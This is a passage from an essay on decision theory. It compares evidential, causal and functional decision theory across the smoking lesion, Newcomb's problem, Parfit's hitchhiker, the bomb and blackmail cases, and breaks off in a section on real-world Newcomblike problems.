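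Schwarz replies with a more detailed version of the story, in which the gene causes a desire so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, and all of them smoke. Susan doesn't have the gene, but she doesn't know that, and like other people without it she would mildly enjoy a cigarette. Suppose half the population has the gene and a tenth of the others smoke. Smoking would make Susan 91% confident that she has the gene, and abstaining would prove that she doesn't. Under EDT, smoking is worth −8.1 to her and abstaining 0, so she gives up a harmless pleasure. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply, because Susan can't tell whether smoking is bad news by her own standards without knowing whether she has the gene.

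Schwarz isn't fully convinced that his version is coherent, and it is hard to believe. One would hardly expect a person to overlook an overwhelming desire, and if Susan feels only a mild one, she has good evidence that she lacks the gene. Still, as Schwarz says, many psychological theories hold that people act on desires they don't know about. He seems right that nothing in EDT rules out such a person.

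### Does thinking it over help?

Eells and Jeffrey both expected deliberation to supply the self-knowledge, so that by the end an agent knows which beliefs and desires are moving her. Eells called this knowledge a metatickle. Brian Skyrms built a model in which deliberation fails to supply it. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Huttegger explains the problem and offers a way around it. Skyrms and Huttegger both discuss Newcomb's problem, but their reasoning also applies to Susan's case.

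With the values used here, Susan prefers to abstain as long as smoking would raise her chance of having the lesion by more than 10 percentage points. If she hasn't yet noticed any urge, the increase starts at about 57 points, so she leans towards abstaining. In Skyrms's model, her choice becomes less informative as she becomes surer of it, so the increase shrinks. Once it drops below 10 points, she leans back towards smoking. Unless she was nearly sure from the start that she would smoke, she ends up at exactly 10 points, where she is indifferent between the two options.

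Huttegger thinks she has stopped deliberating too soon. Her options may be equally good at that moment, but smoking is still evidence about the lesion, so she still has something to learn about herself. In his model, the two conditional probabilities keep moving towards each other for as long as she deliberates, even when she favours neither option, so the point where she stopped is unstable. If she deliberates a little longer, the difference between the probabilities falls below 10 points, and eventually she is certain to choose what CDT recommends.

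The result depends heavily on the assumption that thinking removes the correlation. Huttegger admits that it sometimes won't, for instance when an agent believes that something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what she does. He says such an agent doesn't act with "integrity". David Lewis had already objected that the tickle defence works only for fully rational people, while a decision theory should also advise the partly rational. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of the two theories. That is reasonable for finding out whether they conflict in principle, but it doesn't help somebody who suspects she doesn't know her own beliefs and desires.

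Huttegger's model also leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist like Ahmed, who favours both smoking and one-boxing, needs the defence to work for the smoking lesion but fail for Newcomb's problem. This may be possible, because a predictor might detect something about how people decide that they can't detect themselves. But then the lesion must not also affect decisions in a way people can't detect, and the usual descriptions of the two cases don't settle whether either condition holds.

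### Drawing the arrows

A causal graph makes the gap easier to see. An arrow from one thing to another means that the first directly influences the second. The tickle defence assumes this graph:

lesion → urge → smoking

lesion → cancer

Under CDT, as MacDermott and colleagues explain, the agent cuts the causal arrows into her own act, so smoking gives her no information about cancer. Under EDT she keeps the arrows, so smoking can be evidence of the urge, and therefore of the lesion and of cancer. If she already knows about the urge, smoking gives her no further evidence about cancer. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, regards this as imitating CDT, since the evidentialist in effect holds fixed whatever makes the correlation misleading.

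Suppose the lesion also affects smoking directly, not just through the urge, so that among people with the urge, 90% of those with the lesion smoke but only 50% of those without it do. Given her urge, Susan then has a 94% chance of having the lesion if she smokes and a 64% chance if she abstains. Smoking has an expected value of −8.4 and abstaining −6.4, so under EDT Susan should abstain even though she already knows she has the urge.

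Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which the gene affects whether people carry out an intention to smoke. Ahmed replies, and Schwarz agrees, that Susan's real choice is then between trying to smoke and not trying, and that trying isn't evidence of the gene. But this reply covers only a gene that interferes after the decision. A gene that changed how people weigh risks, or how carefully they think, would also affect whether they try.

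People who formalize the problem have to choose among these graphs. Yudkowsky and Soares had to make the story more precise before they could draw a graph, so in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) they assumed that the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) also has a gene that causes a desire to smoke, and notes that the link between the desire and smoking is only implicit in the story. Under EDT, the agent in that model abstains, which makes sense only if she can't tell what she desires.

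Sjölander's graph shows a further problem with where the correlation comes from. He includes the agent's decision theory and beliefs in the graph, and assumes that the lesion affects neither. If the agent follows EDT or CDT, those two things determine what she does. So if everyone followed one of the two theories, the lesion would have no effect on smoking. The cancer statistics must therefore come at least partly from people who decide in some other way, and if Susan is a convinced evidentialist, she has little reason to think that they apply to her.

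### Robots that don't know what they like

Abram Demski tries to build the strongest version of the case in his post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, and he calls the original problem ill-posed for a similar reason. Evidentialists who understand the story aren't inclined to smoke, so it's inconsistent to say that those with the lesion smoke more.

Demski replaces Susan with robots. Half love smoking and value it at 10. The other half value it at −1, because cigarettes cost money. Each robot has one component that holds its beliefs and another that makes its decisions. The belief component can't access the robot's preferences or observe the decision component, so there is no tickle to notice. A hunter has a list of all the smoke-lovers and will destroy them whether or not they smoke. All robots value being destroyed at −100.

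If the smoke-lovers follow EDT, apart from occasionally smoking at random, they smoke only slightly more often than the other robots. If they smoked no more than the others, smoking would not be evidence that a robot was doomed, so they would start. If they all smoked, smoking would be an almost certain sign of destruction, so they would stop. When the robots smoke at random 1% of the time, the smoke-lovers end up smoking about 1.5% of the time. At that rate, about 60% of the robots that smoke are doomed, compared with 50% of those that don't, and the extra 10 points of risk exactly offset the pleasure of smoking. The smoke-lovers therefore give up nearly all the smoking they would do under CDT, and the hunter still destroys them.

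This is an improvement because the correlation now comes from the robots' own choices, and Demski specifies what they can't know about themselves. Demski concedes that the robots are badly designed, although perhaps not an unrealistic extrapolation of the AI systems of the time.

A comment on the post uses the same robots against CDT. This time they don't mind being destroyed. Smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter goes on to destroy and −90 to one that survives, because survivors get terribly sick, and it is worth −100 to all the others. Not smoking is worth 0. A smoke-lover following CDT thinks it has a 50% chance of being destroyed, values smoking at −40 and abstains. But the hunter destroys every smoke-lover, so smoking would have been worth 10. Under EDT the robot reasons that only a smoke-lover would ever smoke, and it gets the 10. (Another commenter thinks abstaining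 is right, given how little the robot knows.)

The first commenter argues that these robots make a mistake when they work out how likely they are to be the other type of robot but then value the result by their own type's preferences. Schwarz's Susan does the same when she considers that she might have the gene. If the commenter is right, the problem arises because these agents don't know their own preferences, and neither theory was designed for such agents.

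### Paying for false alarms

Isaacs and Levinstein think that EDT is flawed but that the familiar cases don't prove it. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), they point out that Newcomb's problem is a poor test of Lewis's complaint that EDT has people manage the news, because functional decision theory (discussed in the next section) also favours one-boxing, for reasons unrelated to news. They offer a case of their own, which is more unpleasant than the smoking lesion.

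John's captors secretly toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before they do either, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes, and it is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is also red. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees red. Should he pay?

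Imagine 1,000 prisoners whose coin landed tails and 1,000 whose coin landed heads, and count how often they see a red light:

| | Red lights after tails | Red lights after heads | Chance of torture on seeing red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Everyone pays | 1,890 | 290 | 87% |

Paying turns 90 green lights red in each group, which makes a red light slightly weaker evidence of torture. So if John pays, he should think torture a little less likely, and if he dreads it enough, he should pay the dollar according to EDT. Yet 1,000 of the 2,000 prisoners are tortured either way. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-warning service to send extra false warnings. Under CDT and functional decision theory, John should keep his dollar.

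The tickle defence doesn't seem to help here. John learns what he did or will do in the other round from whether he actually pays, and no urge he might notice would replace that information. He also can't claim that people who follow EDT do better, because payers suffer just as often as non-payers and are poorer.

On one view about memory loss, John learns from seeing red only that he sees it at least once, and then paying makes no difference to his estimate. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by adding a second coin that makes one flash bright and the other dim, so that no two experiences are alike. The figures in the table fit that version. Isaacs and Levinstein also concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's advice, but such a requirement sometimes rules out every option, as it did with the psychopath button. An evidentialist's best reply is probably to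 question John's certainty that he always makes the same choice. Isaacs and Levinstein say the case still works if he is merely confident, and that a twin could replace his forgotten self.

Vassend's argument against EDT doesn't rely on Newcomb-like correlations. He argues that the best act is sometimes one that won't influence the outcome the agent cares about, and that EDT can't represent this because it never ranks an act best if the agent thinks the act has no influence. Evidentialists may answer that EDT only covers how to use conditional probabilities, not how to arrive at them. Vassend replies that if evidentialists can arrive at them in any way they like, including by causal reasoning, EDT no longer differs from CDT.

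### What is missing from the story

The smoking lesion is a counterexample to EDT only if EDT recommends that Susan not smoke and that recommendation is wrong. In Newcomb's problem, people argue about whether EDT's recommendation is wrong. Here, hardly anyone disputes that Susan should smoke, so the argument is about what EDT recommends, which depends on probabilities that the usual story omits. With the values used here, EDT recommends against smoking only if smoking would still raise Susan's probability of having the lesion by more than 10 percentage points after she has accounted for everything she has noticed about herself. Whoever tells the story can set that increase at zero, as in Eells's version, or at 30 points by adding one arrow to the causal diagram.

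Both sides can therefore adjust the missing probabilities to get the result they want, like parameters in an overfitted model. An evidentialist who wants EDT to recommend smoking can stipulate that Susan notices her urge to smoke, and a causalist who wants EDT to fail can stipulate that she doesn't. The 2026 essay *how to not do decision theory backwards* criticizes the related habit of starting from the action one wants to recommend and using it to justify claims about how to decide.

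The bare smoking lesion story doesn't refute EDT, and CDT deserves little credit for doing better on it. Schwarz's and Demski's versions do count against EDT, but only as a guide for agents who don't know their own preferences, and CDT may fail for such agents too. John's case is better evidence against EDT because Isaacs and Levinstein state the chances of the coin and the lights and what John believes about his other choice. An evidentialist therefore has to either say which of these stipulations is illegitimate or defend paying the dollar.

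## Does functional decision theory hold up outside the cases it was designed for?

One-boxers agree with evidential decision theory (EDT) about Newcomb's problem, but EDT has trouble with the smoking lesion. Causal decision theory (CDT) handles the smoking lesion but recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper thought this trade-off was unavoidable, because a rational agent couldn't consistently take one box and also smoke. Functional decision theory (FDT) is an attempt to justify both choices with a single rule.

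### From timeless to functional decision theory

In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differ even by causal standards. Suppose a follower of causal decision theory can bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes a prediction, and can bind herself not to smoke before any cancer spreads. She should make the first commitment, because it makes the predictor much more likely to put the million in the box. She should refuse the second, because it won't protect her from cancer. This gives a reason to treat the predictor and the lesion differently without first deciding whether to take one box or whether to smoke.

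Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as if she were determining the conclusion of her reasoning wherever anyone carries it out. *Functional Decision Theory* explains the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. A predictor who has worked through the agent's reasoning is like the second calculator.

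The computer engineer Wei Dai had posted a related proposal, updateless decision theory, on the forum LessWrong in 2009. An updateless agent chooses a policy that specifies what to do after each possible observation. It evaluates each policy using the probabilities it had before observing anything. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combined the two approaches in FDT.

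### The formula

The formula for FDT has the same form as the one for CDT, E[U | do(D = d)], but the agent supposes something different when she values a decision d:

FDT: E[U | do(F(x) = d)]

An agent's decision function turns her beliefs, goals and observation into a decision. Under causal decision theory, she imagines her act changing, along with whatever it causes. Under functional decision theory, she imagines the function's output changing, along with everything that depends on that output, such as the acts of her copies and accurate predictions of what she will do. She needs a graph of these dependencies, much as a causal decision theorist needs a graph of causes. Her observation determines which output she varies, but she doesn't rule out possibilities in which she would have observed something else.

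In functional decision theory's graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's decision function to both the act and the prediction. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same figures as under evidential decision theory.

In the smoking lesion case, the causal graph has no arrow from the agent's decision function to the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares make smoking worth $1,000 and survival $1,000,000, and set the risk of fatal cancer at 99% with the lesion and 1% without it. People with the lesion like smoking and the rest don't, but no one can tell which kind they are. If half of people have the lesion, a smoke-lover values smoking at $500,500 and abstaining at $500,000, so she smokes. The gain is $500 rather than $1,000 because there is a 50% chance that her action is controlled by the decision function of people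 who don't like smoking.

Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless think the lesion case is badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it for a case about termites. A homeowner hears a rumour of an infestation that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor sends her a letter only if one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. If she receives the letter, EDT tells her to pay, because paying would prove that the house has no termites, and no urge she might notice beforehand changes this. FDT tells her to refuse, because a policy of paying costs $1,000 whenever there are no termites and has no effect on whether the house has them.

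### A driver in the desert

FDT gives a different answer from both older theories in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, while FDT recommends paying. If she knows she will keep the money, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind.

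If dying costs the equivalent of $1,000,000, the FDT calculation is:

Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Don't pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

She should therefore pay, even though she is already safe when she does it.

A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if the agent is predicted to leave the $1,000 in the other when she sees both boxes full. Under CDT and EDT, an agent who sees the million should take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Under FDT, she still takes into account that the box might have been empty. If her function's output on seeing the million is to take only that box, she expects $990,010, which includes a 1% chance of finding it empty and taking the $1,000. If the output is to take both, she expects $11,000, so she leaves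 the $1,000.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT | Part in the case for FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box | Answer the designers wanted |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain, unless she notices her urge | Smoke | Answer the designers wanted |
| Termite letter | Don't pay | Pay | Don't pay | Replacement for the lesion |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay | Evidence that FDT beats both rivals |
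| Transparent boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box | Same structure as the hitchhiker |

The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes therefore count as one success at most. They may also not be independent of the theory's design, since Yudkowsky and Soares took their transparent-box problem from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher, whom they name among FDT's forerunners. But FDT's handling of the two cases is some evidence that it was not overfitted. Most people want the hitchhiker to pay and also want the agent with transparent boxes to take both. A theorist who only wanted to match those verdicts would have added a clause to separate the cases. Yudkowsky and Soares kept the rule and rejected the popular verdict on the boxes, arguing that people were responding to the story's framing.

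### Meeting Death again

Causal decision theory gives unstable advice in the Death in Damascus case, where a man must choose between two cities and Death has promised to meet him in the one he is predicted to choose. As soon as he expects to go to one city, the other looks safer. FDT removes this instability by treating Death's location as a prediction that varies with the man's decision function. Since he dies in either city, FDT recommends staying in Damascus, which saves him the fare.

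This case isn't a clean test of FDT, since *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses it to motivate the theory. A variant by Ahmed is better, because Ahmed defends EDT and had no reason to help FDT. In this version, travel is free, the man values his life at $1,000, and he can pay $1 for a random coin whose result Death can't predict. Under FDT, the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499 and choosing either city himself is worth nothing, so he buys the coin. Under CDT, at least one of the cities always seems to be worth $500 or more, so he declines the coin and dies. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, suggests a reply for defenders of CDT. A man torn equally between the cities must break the tie, and the random coin could count as a better tie-breaker than one Death can predict.

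Levinstein and Soares try to rule out such replies by adding a third destination, Mount Olympus, where the man would get to talk to the gods after dying. Dying there is worth $500 to him, dying in either city is worth $0, and surviving on Olympus is worth slightly less than dying in a city. Wherever Death is waiting, the man would do better in a city that Death hasn't chosen, so under CDT either Damascus or Aleppo beats Olympus. Under FDT he climbs Olympus and dies there, an outcome worth $500 to him. EDT also favours staying in Damascus, buying the coin and climbing Olympus, so these cases count against CDT but give no reason to prefer FDT to EDT.

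### A bomb in the left-hand box

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a more uncomfortable case. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the agent would take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation or any future predictor's behavior.

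Under FDT, she should take Left. If her decision function output Left, the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, so there would have been no bomb and she would have saved $100. A policy of taking Left gives her a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of dying, so it beats paying $100 unless she would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid this death. CDT and EDT both favour Right. FDT violates what MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. He thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy this principle.

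Abram Demski, who has worked on updateless theories, replied that the agent resembles a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost, and that knowing the outcome doesn't make the bet a bad one. The comparison is imperfect because the gambler has already placed the bet, whereas the agent can still avoid the loss by paying $100. Demski answers that a decision problem includes the process that put the agent in it, so we should judge the agent's policy by how it does across that whole process.

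Other commenters point out that a hitchhiker who pays also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, because once she is in the city, she is certain that paying will leave her $1,000 poorer. Anyone who thinks paying is rational, and not just decent, must therefore reject the principle. MacAskill can answer that it is beneficial to be the sort of person who keeps such promises, even though each act of paying is irrational.

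What the simulation saw also matters. If it saw no bomb, the predictor learned only what the agent would do without one, and a commenter notes that an updateless agent who sees a bomb can then take Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. She might then take Right for a selfish reason, that her choice matters to her own survival only if she is the real person. But updateless theory can't express this reasoning, because its agents value whole histories of the world without a marker for which person in the history is "me". The commenter thinks this is harmless in a machine designed without selfish values, but a real difficulty for humans, who seem to have them.

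Part of the horror of the bomb case comes from combining an agonizing death with a tiny probability, which people handle badly. Suppose instead that Left carries a $1,000 fine and the predictor errs 1% of the time. A policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $100, so under FDT an agent who can see the fine should still take Left and pay it. That looks much less insane, though it violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly. The bomb tests the same feature of FDT as the transparent boxes, so someone who was content to leave the visible $1,000 in that case has little new reason to object to this one.

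### When do two things run the same algorithm?

FDT favours one-boxing only if the prediction depends on the agent's decision function, and MacAskill points out that it often wouldn't. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and English people two, the predictor could check the agent's nationality. No one has simulated her reasoning, so FDT seems to favour taking both boxes. Yet the usual arguments for one-boxing don't involve how the predictor makes the prediction. Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT favours two-boxing when the predictor looks only at eye colour. But they hold that if Death looks up the man's location in a reliable appointment book, the entry does depend on the man's decision function. The difference makes sense, because a different decision would have required a different entry but not different eyes. However, they give no general rule for telling such cases apart.

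The choice of arrows is therefore the most important one the theory leaves open. Adding an arrow from the decision function to the lesion would make FDT favour abstaining, and removing the arrow to the prediction would make it favour two-boxing. The designers had reasons for their arrows, including a good argument about binding promises, but they also knew which answers they wanted. A causalist needs a graph too, but experiments can often establish what causes what. Nobody has an equivalent method for the dependencies in FDT, a gap that Yudkowsky and Soares call perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

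MacAskill also imagines a lesion that gradually becomes more complicated until it counts as a predictor, and argues that at some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. Defenders reply that every theory has switching points. Someone choosing the cheaper of two hotels will change her mind when one price moves by a penny, but the prices are then so close that her choice hardly matters. In MacAskill's case, if the prediction either depends on the agent's decision or doesn't, the value of one-boxing would jump by nearly a million dollars at the switching point. Defenders need dependence to come in degrees, and Demski suggests how it might. If 10% of Scots take two boxes because of a fairy tale they all read as children, an agent who read it too could regard their choices as varying with hers, so that her choice would slightly change what the predictor expects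 of Scots.

MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and vice versa. If the minus sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators do the same sums in different notations, but if it means "negative", they do different sums, even though the machinery is the same in both cases.

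One commenter answers that the decision problem determines the right translation. If the simulation outputs "une boîte" and the predictor fills the box as a result, it doesn't matter that the agent thinks in English. This resolves the calculator example but not another difficulty that MacAskill raises. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice of box. Demski agrees that a good account must rule this out and regards doing so as one of the main obstacles to developing one.

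### Supposing that arithmetic came out differently

Even if her graph correctly shows what depends on what, an agent using FDT has to imagine her decision function giving an output that it doesn't give. The function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so this is like imagining that 6,288 + 1,048 is 3,159. Claims about what would be true in such impossible situations are called logical counterfactuals, and FDT relies on them in every calculation.

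Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. After the editors rejected the paper, he published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One is that FDT asks the agent to suppose mathematical falsehoods, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If her function outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "two boxes" implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Assigning probabilities to the supposition doesn't solve this, because if she stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, her probabilities become inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Soares use a theorem of Joyce's as a foundation for their theory, but Schwarz doubts that it applies because it assumes consistent probabilities.

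Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and that people often think sensibly about how others predict them. This suggests that a theory of logical counterfactuals may be possible, but it doesn't provide one. Demski reports some progress with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. So far it has produced something closer to the conditional probabilities of EDT than to the counterfactuals FDT needs.

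Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that causalists have the same problem, because a deterministic agent can do only one thing and CDT requires her to imagine doing another. Schwarz replies that a causalist who imagines taking one box is imagining a possible situation, one in which her reasoning came out the other way. He wonders why FDT's defenders don't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is also possible. That would avoid the impossible arithmetic, but FDT's defenders would still have to say what else changes along with the kind of agent she is. If they say that everything correlated with it changes, the smoking lesion becomes a problem again.

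### Paying a blackmailer, having a child

Schwarz also offers two cases of his own. In one, a person has done something that would ruin her if it became public, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and nothing like this will ever happen to her again. Under FDT she should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks refusing is insane, since she is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

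Yudkowsky and Soares accept the same conclusion in a case with larger sums. A blackmailer demands $1,000 and has a program that will otherwise release information that would cost the victim $1,000,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. The victim should therefore refuse, even after the demand arrives and refusing means losing $1,000,000. At an error rate of 0.11%, a policy of refusing costs $1,100 on average, so the victim should pay.

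Some defenders add that the person reading the letter can't assume she is real, because she may be a hypothetical version of herself in the blackmailer's calculations, and that refusing makes this more likely. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

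He also questions whether anyone needs FDT to resist blackmail. A causal agent who is proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to giving in will refuse, so blackmailers will leave her alone too. On this view, an agent can get the benefits that FDT's defenders advertise from what she cares about, without changing how she makes decisions. That works for blackmail and many promises, but it doesn't help a purely selfish agent in the desert.

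In Schwarz's other case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so under FDT he should have children. Suppose he values a good life at 100, a miserable life at 10 and never existing at 0, and thinks that he would still have had a 5% chance of being born if FDT recommended having no children. The expected value to him of that recommendation is then 5, while that of a recommendation to have children is 10. By following FDT, he makes himself miserable to secure a birth that has already happened, whereas a follower of CDT in the same position would have no children and live a good life.

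A commenter on Schwarz's post objects that if father and son are certain to choose alike, the story leads to an endless series of ancestors who all made themselves miserable for the same reason. Schwarz replies that he never assumed certainty. The commenter adds that in the uncertain version FDT still makes the son more likely to exist, but Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which its followers do better here. The father-and-son case may be more damaging than his blackmail case. Defenders can answer the blackmail case by saying that a disposition to refuse can keep blackmailers away from the person who has it, but the son's character had no effect on his father.

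### Why ain'cha rich?

The main argument for FDT is that its followers do better. One-boxers have long made a similar argument against two-boxers, asking "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene observes that evidentialists can make only limited use of this argument, because they end up as poor as causalists when the boxes are transparent. A theory that puts success first also has to succeed in the transparent case.

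Greene suggests treating decision theory as an experimental science, with thought experiments as the trials. On this account, one-boxers and two-boxers are mostly running different experiments, because they vary different things. If an experimenter varies the act and holds fixed everything it doesn't cause, everyone who takes both boxes ends up $1,000 richer than if they had taken one. If she varies the theory that agents follow, starting from the moment they could adopt it, followers of one-boxing theories usually leave with $1 million.

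Greene reviews several success-first theories that predate FDT. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to earlier resolutions, which doesn't help someone who learns about the predictor only after the prediction. Christopher Meacham's theory has agents follow the strategy they would have chosen before they had any evidence. It needs its causal form to allow smoking in the lesion case, but that form's advice in Newcomb's problem depends on the probability the agent would have assigned, before having any evidence, to the prediction being still to come. FDT avoids this difficulty because the dependence it uses has nothing to do with time. Greene proposes that any success-first theory should at least favour one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. FDT does both, but its designers set out to get those two answers, so this tells us little about how well it generalizes.

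Greene's experiment also supports FDT less than it may seem to. If someone made the prediction before the agent was born, her decision theory can't have influenced it, and Greene says the experiment then measures something else, such as the success of whoever designed her. The experiment therefore can't test the father-and-son case, or the bomb case if the predictor died before the agent was born. FDT still recommends misery in the first case and Left in the second, but its defenders can't justify those recommendations by the success of people who adopt the theory.

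MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares confuse the question of which act is right with the question of which way of making decisions is best to have. CDT can assess both, and can imply that it is rational to refuse to pay the driver $1,000 even though it is best to be the kind of person who pays. Which way of making decisions is best also depends on the world. If someone burned followers of FDT at the stake, it would be better to follow any other theory.

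Demski replies that the separation is itself a weakness. Given the chance, followers of CDT and EDT would often arrange to follow FDT in later problems, while followers of FDT would keep it. It does seem odd for a theory of rational choice to recommend its own replacement, and this gives some reason to favour FDT, independent of anyone's view about Newcomb's problem. Some causalists, including Joyce, accept this and say that a rational agent may have good reason to make herself irrational later.

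### Which problems are fair?

No decision theory can win in every problem, because someone could always punish its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim success for functional decision theory (FDT) only in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They say they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

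Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their definition of fairness is informal, and they give an awkward example. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while followers of CDT and EDT may win. The game seems rigged against the FDT agent, even though nobody asks which theory a player follows. Greene requires that rewards not essentially refer to the agent's decision theory, but it is still unclear whether the copy counts as such a reference. Schwarz objects that causalists could define fairness their own way and exclude Newcomb's problem, since the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't control. He thinks the reading on which FDT usually wins is "tailored to FDT".

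The argument resumed in 2026, after a blogger attacked FDT on LessWrong with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A predictor offers the agent the usual choice but has put the million in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. One-boxers now leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to the attack, points out that the case penalizes one-boxers only if the predictor's simulation of the agent mistakenly believes it is in the original problem. If the simulation knows it might be part of Newcomb's Revenge, FDT favours taking both boxes there as well, and the agent gets $1,001,000. If the predictor may deceive the simulation, every case that punishes one-boxers has an opposite case that rewards them. On this argument, the rigged cases cancel out, and only the fair ones should influence our choice of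 theory.

The cancellation requires giving each case and its mirror image equal weight, but the symmetry of their descriptions doesn't show that they are equally likely. A different mirror image helps FDT more. Suppose a predictor rewards people for taking both boxes in the very problem they face. FDT then recommends taking both, so FDT's followers do as well as CDT's. CDT, unlike FDT, still recommends taking both when the reward is for taking one.

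Demski proposes a more precise class of problems, the one-player games of standard game theory, in which chance and the player's own policy determine everything that happens. An updateless agent by definition picks the policy with the highest expected value at the start of the game, so no theory can do better by that measure. But a critic who thinks an agent should be judged from the moment she sees the bomb has no reason to accept that measure.

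Games with several players are harder, and they contributed to the doubts of Wei Dai, who started the work on updateless decision theory. In 2023 Dai was no longer sure this work was on the right track and thought it had shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realized. Dai's list of unsolved problems included selfish values and how people who can't read their own source code should reason about which other decisions depend on theirs.

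Another of Dai's puzzles challenges the claim that FDT wins in fair problems. Suppose 90% of a large population follow FDT and 10% follow CDT, and strangers pair up at random for a single Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing each other's theory. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, that player gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Followers of FDT cooperate, because if the function they share had "defect" as its output, everyone would defect and get only $1,000. They average 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Followers of CDT defect and average 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000. The payoffs depend only on what the players do, and nobody is deceived or punished for holding a theory. Any one follower of FDT would have averaged $1,000 more by following CDT, although they would all be far poorer if they switched together.

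## Does anyone actually face a problem like Newcomb's?

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory disagree only when a choice is linked to something it doesn't cause, and so far most examples of such links have involved invented predictors and lesions. If these links hardly ever occur in real life, handling them badly is only a minor flaw in a theory. In *Newcomblike decision problems*, Yudkowsky calls a problem Newcomblike if the choice correlates with the outcome other than through its physical consequences. He suggests that voting may be the most realistic example, because a large electorate probably contains people who decide much as any given voter does.

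### Job interviews and honest faces

Nate Soares thinks most decisions that involve other people are like Newcomb's problem, and that a perfect predictor just makes the problem easier to see. His *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014) points out that people constantly reveal how they will act through their faces, posture and habits, and that others use this information. When he worked at Google and needed several team leads to approve a project, he pitched it differently to each, according to how he expected them to decide.

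His main example is a job interview. The candidate walks in looking confident or shy, which sways the interviewer, and then acts boldly or timidly.

| | Looked confident | Looked shy |
|---|---|---|
| Acts boldly | Hired, worth $100,000 | Laughed at, −$10 |
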